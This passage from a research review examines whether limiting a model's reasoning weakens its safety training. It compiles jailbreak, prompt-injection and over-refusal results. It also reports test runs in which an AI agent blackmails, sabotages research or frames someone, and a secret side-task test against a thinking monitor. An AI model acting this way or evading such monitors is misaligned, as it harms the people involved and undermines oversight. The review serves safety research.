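This appears to match the theory's prediction, but Yuan and colleagues doubt that reasoning led the models to honesty. Another model tried to predict each decision from the deliberation that came before it was revealed. It was right about 97% of the time when the decision was honest and 53%, close to chance, when it was deceptive. Rewording the prompt, sampling again or adding noise to the model's internal state also changed deceptive answers far more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest that deliberation mostly perturbs the model until it settles on its more stable answer.

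On that account, thinking returns a model to a default, whereas in the theory it moves the agent away from one. Some of the effect may come from the instruction to deliberate, which could make a model more honest before it starts reasoning. The experiment also measured what the models recommended, not what they would do.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) controls for this better. It gives a model the same dilemma twice, once as an observer who says what is right and once as the person who has to act. In one dilemma, a hospital clerk's job depends on reporting an average wait of under 30 minutes when the true figure is 38. Before acting, the model writes up to 512 tokens, either reasoning about what is at stake or restating the situation without judging it. Both conditions allow the same amount of computation, so any difference in how the model acts comes from what it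 wrote.

Compared with restating, reasoning lowered the probability of the wrong action by 8 points in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and by 35 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These two drops aren't comparable, because OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the limit. In the Llama model, even 64 tokens of reasoning lowered the probability by about 20 points. Naming the moral norm, with no reasoning, produced about a third of OLMo-3's improvement.

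The same study compared two models that Meta and the research institute Ai2 had each fine-tuned from the same Llama-3.1 base model. When the models answered without reasoning, pressure pushed Meta's version toward the wrong action by 2.8 points more than it shifted that model's judgment. For Ai2's version, the difference was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Because the two share a base model, fine-tuning must have produced the difference in how they respond without reasoning.

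Turning thinking on or off changes few moral verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five leading models on 100 scenarios, with thinking on and with it off or at its minimum, and between 1% and 9% of the verdicts changed. The study took only three samples per scenario, so some of those changes are probably noise.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, may come from fine-tuning. If it does, and a short reasoning budget pushes a model back toward its pretrained prior, then a short budget should reduce sycophancy. There is little evidence that it does. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) gave models a hint favoring a particular answer and concluded that reasoning reduces sycophancy in the final answer but can also disguise it. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images, longer reasoning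 was associated with slightly more sycophancy in some conditions and slightly less in others.

Sycophancy can also develop during thinking. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's internal state whether it would side with the user. The probes were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, where guessing gives 50%, and 73% to 78% accurate by the sentence in which the model committed to an answer. Before any thinking, refusals were much more predictable than sycophancy, so limiting thinking could change sycophancy more than refusal.

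### A flawed objective as a defense of the theory

A defender of the theory can reply that all these models are getting closer to what they value, and that training left them valuing something other than accuracy or safety. Let V be safety, or anything else an outsider cares about, and let U be the utility the model actually acquired. As α rises,

d E[V] / dα = Cov(U, V),

with the covariance taken over the agent's current choices. Thinking makes the agent safer when its safer options also have higher acquired utility, and less safe when they have lower.

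More search (a higher α) can first make good answers more likely and then make them less likely. Suppose an agent by default gives a good answer 30% of the time, a poor one 69% of the time, and one that exploits a fault in its training reward 1% of the time. If the acquired utilities of these answers are 0.8, 0 and 1, the good answer's share rises from 30% at α = 0 to 86% at α = 4, then falls to 35% at α = 20, where the exploit's share is 65%.

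Some of the evidence fits this reply. Reblitz-Richardson also built a second set of 264 dilemmas, written by Claude and GPT models, in which following a written approval procedure allows a loss to someone absent, while openly breaking the procedure prevents it. GPT-OSS-20B chose to protect the person in 140 of 258 usable cases without thinking, but in only 65 after thinking. OLMo-3 also moved toward following the procedure. Llama-3.1 moved toward contacting the approver, which follows the procedure but comes too late to prevent the loss. If training taught these models to value stated rules, more thinking would bring them closer to the rule whether or not the rule protects anyone.

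Gema and colleagues found a similar result for accuracy. They worded trivial questions to look like famous puzzles, such as a version of the birthday paradox where the only question is how many rooms there are. The models treated the questions as the famous puzzles and applied the complicated solutions. o3 became more accurate when extra distractors hid the resemblance. This suggests that training had rewarded elaborate answers to prompts that look like known problems.

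The trouble with the reply is that it can explain almost anything if the utilities are free to take whatever values fit the data. It still leaves at least three things to test:

- When a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, a share that rises and then falls would contradict the theory for any fixed utilities. Researchers have to check this one prompt at a time, because an average can rise and fall when different prompts move in opposite directions.
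- Researchers can measure the utilities separately, for example with the reward function from training. Reblitz-Richardson's observer question does something like this. GPT-OSS-20B's separate verdict agreed with the action it took after thinking, and not its quick choice, in 25 of 31 decisive cases. But the verdict also came after thinking, so it isn't fully independent.
- A flawed objective should eventually produce the same mistake every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found instead that when models reason for longer, more of their error is inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain part of this, but the pattern also held for a fixed task and budget.

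Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support the claim that short budgets undo safety training. A short budget would make a model with a flawed objective safer wherever its default is safer than its goal. The reply also doesn't show whether the default comes from pretraining. Researchers can test that with the reversion measure R(b), whatever the utilities are.

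## Safety training with long, short and no reasoning

Some developers train a model to reason its way to a refusal. If the refusal depends on that reasoning, a short reasoning budget should weaken it even without any pull toward the pretrained prior. Studies that vary the amount of reasoning in safety training suggest that refusals need far less of it than mathematics does, but few of them test the finished model with its reasoning limited.

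### Deliberative alignment

The best-known method of this kind is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and its successors. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why earlier chat models failed: they had to respond instantly, and they had to infer the safety rules from labeled examples without ever reading them. The new training had four steps:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
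2. It placed the relevant part of a written safety policy in the model's instructions and had the model think about a prompt and answer it. A reward model that could also read the policy filtered the results.
3. It deleted the policy from the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the prompts, thinking and answers that remained. The thinking still referred to the policy, so the model learned to recall the rules from memory and apply them.
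4. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's use of its thinking, with rewards from a model that could read the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a message encoded by shifting each letter 13 places. The model decodes it in its thinking and finds a request for help taking payments on a porn site without the police tracing them. It recalls the rule against helping people break the law and refuses. The user also tells the model not to print the decoded message, so without thinking, the model would have nowhere to write out the decoding.

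A short reasoning budget should weaken safety more here than after any other kind of safety training. All the safety examples contain policy reasoning before the answer, and the only earlier fine-tuning taught the model to be helpful. None of these four steps teaches the model to refuse when its thinking block is empty. Without that reasoning, it would return to the helpful behavior it learned in the first step, not to its pretrained prior. That could be worse, because a helpful model would answer a harmful request well, while a base model may only ramble.

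OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, which also learned to reason over written policies, show some evidence of such damage. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on the harmful requests in AdvBench with one type of adversarial prompt. Attack success was 0% with thinking and 35.2% without it. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B was also the only model that complied more without thinking in the experiments by Ri and colleagues. Still, nearly two thirds of the attacks on the larger model failed without any thinking, so some of its safety must carry over to direct answers. An unfamiliar format could also explain part of the loss.

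In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi interprets OpenAI's results as showing that o1 did somewhat better with more computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. This evidence is about more thinking and doesn't cover o1 with no thinking. The post compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual, which is a great strategy if they have the time.

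### Unsafe answers that resemble an earlier model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) come close to measuring reversion directly in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They taught small chat models, such as Qwen2.5-Instruct, to reason about safety by imitating larger reasoning models, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. On many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer, the models answered safely more than half the time.

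They also compared each trained model with the same model before this training. The two had a lower KL divergence and more similar internal states on unsafe answers than on safe ones. When they sampled eight answers and kept the one whose internal state differed most from the earlier model's, attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. The method still worked after a further round of reinforcement learning.

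Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe answers come from the earlier model. That model was already a chat model, so their finding is not evidence of a return to the pretrained prior. Thinking was also on throughout, so a lack of it can't have caused the unsafe answers.

The new training mainly added policy reasoning and refusals, so any answer without them will look more like the earlier model's. A low KL divergence from the earlier model may therefore show only that the model didn't refuse, whatever the reason. A researcher could test this by checking whether unsafe answers are closer to the earlier model's than ordinary helpful answers to harmless prompts are.

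### Reasoning of different lengths in the training data

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 safe responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 answers to harmless ones. They changed only the reasoning in the safe responses:

- For unguided long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 responded in its usual way.
- For guided long reasoning, they told R1 to assess the risks first and, if it found any, to refuse without considering alternatives.
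- For short reasoning, GPT-4o wrote a brief assessment.
- For template reasoning, GPT-4o went through a fixed list of eight kinds of harm.
- For no reasoning, every response was an empty thinking block and the same one-sentence refusal.

The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over 50 harmful questions asked plainly and in two adversarial forms. The over-refusal rate on 150 harmless prompts is in brackets.

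| Safety training data | R1-7B | R1-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.3 (0.8) | 60.0 (2.6) | 60.0 (2.7) | 52.0 (2.0) |
| Unguided long reasoning | 38.0 (2.7) | 36.0 (1.3) | 58.0 (2.7) | 31.3 (0.7) |
| Guided long reasoning | 6.7 (6.7) | 6.0 (5.3) | 6.7 (10.7) | 3.3 (7.3) |
| Short reasoning | 7.3 (12.0) | 6.0 (6.7) | 12.7 (6.0) | 1.3 (2.7) |
| Template reasoning | 4.0 (10.7) | 7.3 (6.0) | 2.7 (14.7) | 2.7 (6.0) |
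| No reasoning | 63.3 (10.0) | 34.7 (2.0) | 1.3 (4.0) | 26.7 (3.3) |

Short and template reasoning worked about as well as guided long reasoning. Each attack success rate comes from 150 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. All three methods kept average scores on mathematics and programming within about five points of the original model's. Zhang and colleagues found that the long reasoning mostly added other interpretations of the user's motives, such as curiosity, which rarely changed the verdict.

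The content of the reasoning mattered much more than its length. Unguided reasoning from R1 was also long, yet it left attack success above 30% in every model. The main cause was a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call weak vacillation, in which the model rejects the harmful request but hesitates over a harmless-looking part of the prompt, such as a persona it is supposed to adopt. A safety filter doesn't catch this, because nothing in the text is dangerous. Filtering the data doubled the share of examples with the pattern, from 33% to 66%. In a test on R1-7B, removing those examples as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

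Training with no reasoning did not make R1-7B safer, and it made the other two R1 models only partly safe. It also reduced R1-32B's score on the MATH-500 test from 92.2% to 52.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safe decisions need at least a little reasoning. Qwen3-14B is a clear exception. It became safer with this training data than with any other and seldom refused harmless prompts, but its score on programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

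Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, found a similar split. They trained each model on safety data it had written itself, then repeated the training with the reasoning removed from the refusals but kept in the answers to harmless prompts. Their overall error rate averages three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate.

| Model | Before safety training | Refusals with reasoning | Refusals without reasoning |
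|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| R1-8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |

Without the reasoning, R1-7B lost the entire benefit of the training and R1-8B lost most of it, while Qwen3-0.6B did slightly better. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts a model's reasoning habits. That would explain why Qwen3 does better, because its developers had already trained it to answer after an empty thinking block. Two Qwen3 models are weak evidence for this explanation. If it is right, the damage comes from the format and not from any need to reason about harm.

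Training a model to refuse without reasoning about the request can also make it refuse harmless requests. Lee and colleagues tested an existing method, DirectRefusal, that puts a fixed piece of thinking before each refusal. It cut R1-8B's harmful responses on StrongReject from 54.0% to 0.6%, but over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 50.0%. Ri and colleagues found the same tendency, usually milder, in most of the defenses they tried.

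Zhang's group and Lee's group showed that a model can learn to be safe with brief reasoning. Neither group varied the reasoning budget after training, so a model trained on long reasoning might still become unsafe when its reasoning is cut short.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested whether refusals depend on reasoning by disabling the neurons most important for reasoning. Performance on reasoning tasks dropped sharply, while refusals barely changed. The paper presents this as a sign that current safety training is superficial, but the result also suggests that a model can still refuse when its reasoning budget is short. Yan and colleagues had found that disabling refusal neurons makes models worse at mathematics, which seems to conflict with this finding. But the two studies disabled different sets of neurons, so both could be right.

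### Guard models with one sentence of reasoning

A guard model is a separate model that checks prompts and responses for harm. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a guard model with different amounts of reasoning. The full reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1, averaged about 300 tokens, and the shortest version was a single sentence of about 15 tokens.

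The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of harmful items they caught with the share of flagged items that were actually harmful. Some tests used standard definitions of harm, and others used custom policies that could contradict the training data, for example by allowing slurs in a game.

| Guard model | Standard definitions | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
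| Trained with one sentence | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Trained with full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

With standard definitions, one sentence of reasoning did as well as 15. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model on examples half with reasoning and half without, with a marker indicating which mode to use. This model is more relevant to short budgets because they tested the same weights with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off made no difference with the standard definitions and lowered the score by 0.013 with custom policies.

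This pattern fits recognition failure. A model can apply rules it learned in training in one pass, but it needs some reasoning to apply a new rule that conflicts with them. However, all the differences are small, and a guard model only classifies text, so it doesn't have to choose between helping a user and refusing. In a chat model, reversion would appear in that choice.

### The share of thinking spent on safety

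A model can think at length while hardly considering safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, labeled whether each sentence of Qwen3-1.7B's thinking concerned safety. They used two collections of harmful prompts. One contained prompts with and without added attacks, and the other contained prompts graded by complexity.

| Prompts | Average thinking tokens | Share on safety when it complied | Share on safety when it refused | Attack success |
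|---|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, plain | 596 | 17.6% | 36.8% | 34% |
| SorryBench, with attacks | 743 | 15.7% | 27.9% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

The model thought longest about the most complex prompts and was least safe on them, because most of the extra thinking was about the task rather than safety. Wei and colleagues argue that models need more safety reasoning to refuse complex attacks, and prove it for a simplified model. In the proof, a prompt mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones, so the harmful idea makes up only 1/(k + 1) of the prompt. The number of safety judgments the model needs before it refuses grows at least in proportion to k. If real models behave similarly, a fixed reasoning budget will be enough for plain requests and too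 small for elaborate ones, as recognition failure predicts.

The table alone can't show that safety reasoning causes refusals. A model that is already going to refuse will naturally write about why.

Wei and colleagues' training method provides a better test. It first teaches a model to begin its thinking with a paragraph about safety. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for giving the right amount of detail in that paragraph and, separately, for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The full method lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 7.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 70.9% to 15.8% in Qwen3-1.7B. Over-refusal rose from 0.8% to 9.6% in the larger model and from 2.4% to 8.8% in the smaller one.

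After the first stage, Qwen3-1.7B's attack success rate was 36.1%. Rewarding only the safety paragraph lowered it to 34.4%, and rewarding only the answer lowered it to 22.3%. Better safety reasoning therefore did little by itself, though it helped when the training also rewarded the right decision.

### Deciding before the thinking starts

*SafeChain* found that the R1 distilled models were much safer with no thinking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, use this in a method called PreSafe. They give prompts to a safe model, which can be the same reasoning model with its thinking off, and record its refusals. They then train a small classifier to predict those refusals and use it to estimate the probability of refusal for many more prompts.

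Chen and colleagues next train the reasoning model to refuse harmful prompts before it starts thinking, and to think as usual about harmless ones. During this training, an added layer is trained to predict the classifier's probability from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. This pushes the model to represent the danger before it writes anything. They discard both the layer and the classifier afterwards.

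The table compares PreSafe with R2D, an earlier method that trains a model to reason about safety while it thinks. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful StrongReject prompts refused, the percentage of everyday harmless instructions refused and, in brackets, the sensitivity (d′) calculated from the two percentages.

| Model | Original | R2D | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 34.0 / 4.0 (1.3) | 83.7 / 38.2 (1.3) | 94.6 / 11.4 (2.8) |
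| R1-8B | 47.1 / 4.4 (1.6) | 91.9 / 44.8 (1.5) | 92.9 / 7.0 (2.9) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 / 16.8 (1.6) | 90.6 / 50.0 (1.3) | 97.1 / 10.4 (3.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6 / 11.8 (1.8) | 98.5 / 71.8 (1.6) | 95.5 / 10.8 (2.9) |

R2D made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often, while d′ stayed about the same or fell slightly. PreSafe made them much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and their mathematics and science scores stayed close to those of the original models. However, the harmless prompts were easy, so PreSafe might do worse on innocent questions that sound alarming. Even the original models were recorded as refusing around 10% of everyday instructions, which is strangely high, and the automated judge may have counted other failures to answer as refusals.

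The added layer helped most with disguised requests. Without it, R1-7B's attack success rate rose from 5.4% to 11.2% on StrongReject and from 18.8% to 53.6% on WildJailbreak.

PreSafe gives some reason to doubt that short budgets undo safety training, because its safest available teacher can be the reasoning model with thinking turned off. A model that refuses before it thinks should be largely unaffected by a cut to its thinking, although Chen and colleagues didn't test different budgets. The method is weakest against harm that the model can't recognize in one pass. Attack success on WildJailbreak was still 14.0% to 24.8% across the six models they trained, and a request like o1's coded message would probably get through.

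### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

Safety training can't cover every situation, so it matters whether a model applies what it learned to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with scenarios in which an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of runs.

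Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. In the most efficient training data, a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, so the AI itself faces no temptation. Three million tokens of this data worked as well on the test scenarios as 85 million tokens of examples that closely matched those scenarios, and better on a broader audit of misaligned behavior.

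The explanations in this data were part of the visible reply, and thinking was off in all of the training examples. Training on explanations can therefore improve a model's behavior without the model practicing them in its thinking. In the published test excerpts, models weigh their options in writing before they act, and Kutasov and colleagues don't compare results with thinking on and off. The trained models may therefore still need to write out their deliberation to behave well.

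*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) concludes that explicit lists of rules in deliberative alignment led models to match prompts against the list, so they refused harmless requests and missed dangers that weren't on it. Training on varied cases worked better.

Kutasov and colleagues also make the strongest case so far that the pretrained prior can affect a tuned model's conduct. They suggest that Sonnet 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of chats, with few examples of agents using tools. In an unfamiliar scenario, they think, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in fiction. Two results support them:

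- Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- Training a base model on new documents about Claude's principles and stories of well-behaved AIs, before the same later fine-tuning, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The second result is good causal evidence because the researchers changed only what the model had learned from documents. But in this account, the model reverts because of a gap in its safety training, not a lack of computation. Limiting reasoning could expose such a gap if a developer trained the model to be safe only when it thinks at length. An empty thinking block would then also be an unfamiliar situation, and the model might fall back on older behavior. Adding examples without thinking to the safety training could close the gap, whereas having the model think more when it answers would only hide it.

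### Training and testing at the budgets in use

A developer who offers a low effort setting or an off switch should therefore include safety examples in those modes. The guard model trained in both modes suggests that this can have very little downside. If software may also cut the thinking short, some examples should include thinking that ends early. It would also make sense to put the safety reasoning first, as Wei and colleagues do, so that a cut removes reasoning about the task instead. None of these studies has tested that combination on a chat model.

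Safety training at several reasoning lengths may not make a model equally safe at all of them. Balaji and colleagues rewarded safety at every length, but their models still resisted fewer jailbreaks when their reasoning was short.

Safety tests should cover each reasoning setting that users can choose, with the same plain, disguised and harmless prompts each time. They also need enough prompts to detect differences between settings. With 150 harmful prompts per setting, a rise in attack success from 6% to 12% could be due to chance, but with 600 that would be very unlikely.

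## What developers report for deployed models with thinking on and off

Anthropic has tested several generations of Claude with thinking on and off and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These cards cover models that people use, and their test sets are much larger than those in most academic studies. They are good evidence of how much safety a user loses by turning thinking off, but weaker evidence of why the loss occurs.

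### Plain requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests in several languages, with tens of thousands of prompts per model. The harmful prompts clearly broke Anthropic's rules, such as requests for ransomware that spreads through a company's network. The harmless ones touched on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 97.92% of the harmful prompts in standard mode and 98.94% with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it answers. Harmful responses were therefore about half as common with extended thinking.

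Anthropic continued the comparison in two cards from February 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first three rows of the table come from the 2025 card, the next four from the Opus 4.6 card and the last from the Sonnet 4.6 card.

| Model | Attack success: thinking off | On | Over-refusal: thinking off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
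| Sonnet 3.7 | 1.73% | 0.35% | 0.64% | 0.26% |
| Opus 4 | 2.08% | 1.06% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Sonnet 4 | 1.41% | 0.60% | 0.43% | 0.03% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63% | 1.47% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.55% | 1.05% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.43% | 0.18% | 0.74% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.47% | 0.26% | 0.80% | 0.56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.81% | 0.42% | 0.50% | 0.32% |

All eight models complied with about 1.5 to 5 times as many harmful prompts with thinking off as with it on. Because the rates were so low, the largest gap was only 1.4 percentage points.

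Seven of the eight models also refused more harmless prompts with thinking off, although for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 the difference is within the margin of error. A rise in both errors fits recognition failure better than reversion. Ri and colleagues found a different pattern in four open models, where removing the thinking reduced one error and increased the other. Their prompts were much harder, which may explain the different result.

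Anthropic adds that the remaining harmful responses from the 2025 models came mostly from failing to notice a subtle harmful intention. This remark covers responses with thinking on and off together, so it supports recognition failure only indirectly. Some later failures don't fit that explanation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, that model scored slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 mainly because its advice on using illegal drugs more safely sometimes included specific doses. A model can recognize what such a user wants and still misjudge how much detail to give.

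None of these comparisons includes a base model, so they can't measure reversion, but they can give a rough idea of its possible size. Suppose Opus 4's base model would respond harmlessly to 20% of the harmful prompts. Turning thinking off would then move Opus 4 1.3% of the way from its behavior with thinking on to the base model's, or about 12% of the way in log odds. Under the same assumption, the figures for Sonnet 3.7, which had the largest drop, are 1.7% and 23%. On either scale, both models stay much closer to their behavior with thinking on than to the assumed base model's.

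Even that small difference may reflect how much safety training each mode received, since Anthropic can train and correct a model in each mode before release. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts with images, and reduced it with further training. A developer that found a large gap between modes would probably try to fix that too. The published figures describe finished models, so they could understate how much thinking contributes in a model that hasn't been trained to behave safely without it.

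The gap between thinking on and off was much larger for jailbreaks. In the 2025 tests, a version of Claude without safety training rewrote harmful requests using several known techniques. At least one rewrite worked on Opus 4 for 18.2% of the requests with thinking off and 2.2% with it on. For Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 32.0% and 10.2%. The test had no harmless prompts, so thinking may simply have made the models more cautious with any prompt in that style. Anthropic also found that extended thinking led to better decisions in long conversations, particularly about cyberattacks and self-harm.

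### Less obvious requests

By early 2026, the standard prompts had become too easy to reveal much, so Anthropic generated 70,000 harder harmful prompts and 70,000 harder harmless ones, all in English. The purpose of the harmful prompts was harder to detect. The harmless ones included elaborate justifications. In one, a medical student describes a hospital presentation at length before asking a simple question about the symptoms of chemical exposure.

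| Model | Attack success: thinking off | On | Over-refusal: thinking off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.62% | 0.58% | 0.17% | 0.18% |

Thinking nearly doubled the attack success rate against Haiku 4.5, a change far outside the margin of error. It also made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts. If we count every harmless response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, Haiku's sensitivity (d′), which measures how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, is about 3.8 with thinking on and off. Thinking therefore raised Haiku's threshold for refusing without changing how well it told the prompts apart. Ri and colleagues saw a shift in the same direction in three of the open models they tested.

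Sonnet 4.5 gained more from thinking. Its over-refusal rate fell by more than half while its attack success rate barely changed, so d′ rose from about 3.3 to 3.7. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed backstory as a sign of deception, whereas Anthropic says Opus 4.6 focuses on what the user is asking for. Thinking may have helped Sonnet 4.5 do the same.

These results fit poorly with the recognition-failure explanation. If thinking mainly helps a model notice hidden harm, it should reduce attack success more on the harder prompts than on the plain ones. It did so only for Opus 4.5, by a few hundredths of a point. However, the two sets also differ in language and subject, and the harm in the harder prompts is fairly easy to spot. One is a request for ways to find young people leaving foster care who have no family support and contact them with offers of housing, "while maintaining communication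 control".

### Instructions planted in what a model reads

Attacks that use planted instructions are called prompt injection. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against models without extra safeguards. The first four rows come from the February 2026 cards and the last three from the Sonnet 5 card of June 2026.

| Model and test date | Coding: thinking off | On | Computer use: thinking off | On | Browser: thinking off | On |
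|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, February | 31.6 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 41.8 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Opus 4.5, February | 0.7 | 0.3 | 35.4 | 28.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Opus 4.6, February | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, February | 0.1 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6, June | 45.3 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| Opus 4.8, June | 17.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
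| Sonnet 5, June | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

In coding, thinking made models less vulnerable whenever attacks succeeded often enough to measure a difference. In the browser tests, it made them more vulnerable in four of the seven comparisons. The clearest case is Opus 4.8, where attackers given 10 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and 60 with it off, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.8's computer-use result is much less certain. Thinking slightly raised the share of successful attempts but reduced the number of scenarios with at least one success from nine of 14 to seven.

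Opus 4.6 also did worse with thinking on in a separate injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside testing partner. Given 100 attempts, attackers had a 21.7% chance of success with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic couldn't explain this, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios and the model's responses private. The company said that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, and that none of its other injection tests of Opus 4.6 showed the same problem. The claim about the other tests is correct, but the claim about earlier models needs a qualification, because the same card's tables show Sonnet 4.5 doing worse with thinking in both computer use and the browser.

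If models revert toward their pretrained prior when thinking is off, planted instructions should work better in that mode. The coding results fit this prediction, but many of the browser results contradict it. Sonnet 5 better shows what training can achieve, because it resisted nearly all coding and browser attacks with thinking on or off, although thinking still helped it resist attacks in computer use.

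### Factual answers and hidden sabotage

More thinking also had mixed effects on honesty about facts. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 obscure questions without web search and scored it by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so admitting that it didn't know was better than answering wrongly. Extended thinking raised the score, but a setting that encouraged still more reasoning lowered it again because it added more wrong answers than right ones.

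Thinking can also make a model safer by giving people something to inspect. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 had to carry out a secret side task without making an older Claude model suspicious. In a new high-effort mode, both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 thought far more and almost always revealed the side task in their thinking. Anthropic concludes that modes with less thinking would modestly increase the risk if a model like Sonnet 4.6 were misaligned. The risk would increase because the monitor would have less to read, even if the model behaved no worse.

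### One average for two modes

By June 2026, Anthropic had stopped publishing separate thinking-on and thinking-off results for harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic explains in the Sonnet 5 card that it now combines the two modes for models that let users turn thinking off, which covers the Sonnet and Opus models in that card. Mythos and Fable models always think, so they have only thinking-on results. Anthropic made this change to standardize reporting across models with different options.

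| Model | Modes included | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Both, combined | 3.35% | 0.59% |
| Opus 4.8 | Both, combined | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Fable 5 | Thinking only | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Mythos 5 | Thinking only | 2.91% | 0.03% |

An outside reader can no longer tell from the average how safe Sonnet 5 is with thinking off. If the average weights the two modes equally, the attack success rate with thinking off could be anywhere from zero to 6.7%. The average also wouldn't show whether thinking made the model comply with more harmful requests, as it did for Haiku 4.5.

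The new rule also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Fable 5's attack success rate is 0.29 points lower than Sonnet 5's, but a difference in reporting could account for the whole gap, since Opus 4's rate with thinking in 2025 was 0.51 points lower than its average over both modes. Leaving out answers given without thinking may also explain some of the very low over-refusal rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

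Anthropic could easily have kept separating these results by thinking mode, since the same card still does so for prompt injection. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also doesn't separate its results on harmful and harmless requests by mode, but it does separate the bare model from the version on Claude.ai, which receives additional written instructions from Anthropic. Those instructions cut Sonnet 5's attack success rate from 3.35% to 0.80%, nearly as large a proportional drop as Sonnet 3.7 got from thinking, but raised its over-refusal rate from 0.59% to 1.54%.

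Separate results would also be harder to interpret for newer models. Opus 4.6 has an adaptive mode that sets its own amount of thinking for each prompt, and the effort setting affects how often it thinks at length. An obviously harmful request might get very little thinking even with the mode on. Readers would need to know how many tokens the model wrote, as well as its mode, to learn how much the reasoning itself matters.

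### Comparisons across cards and companies

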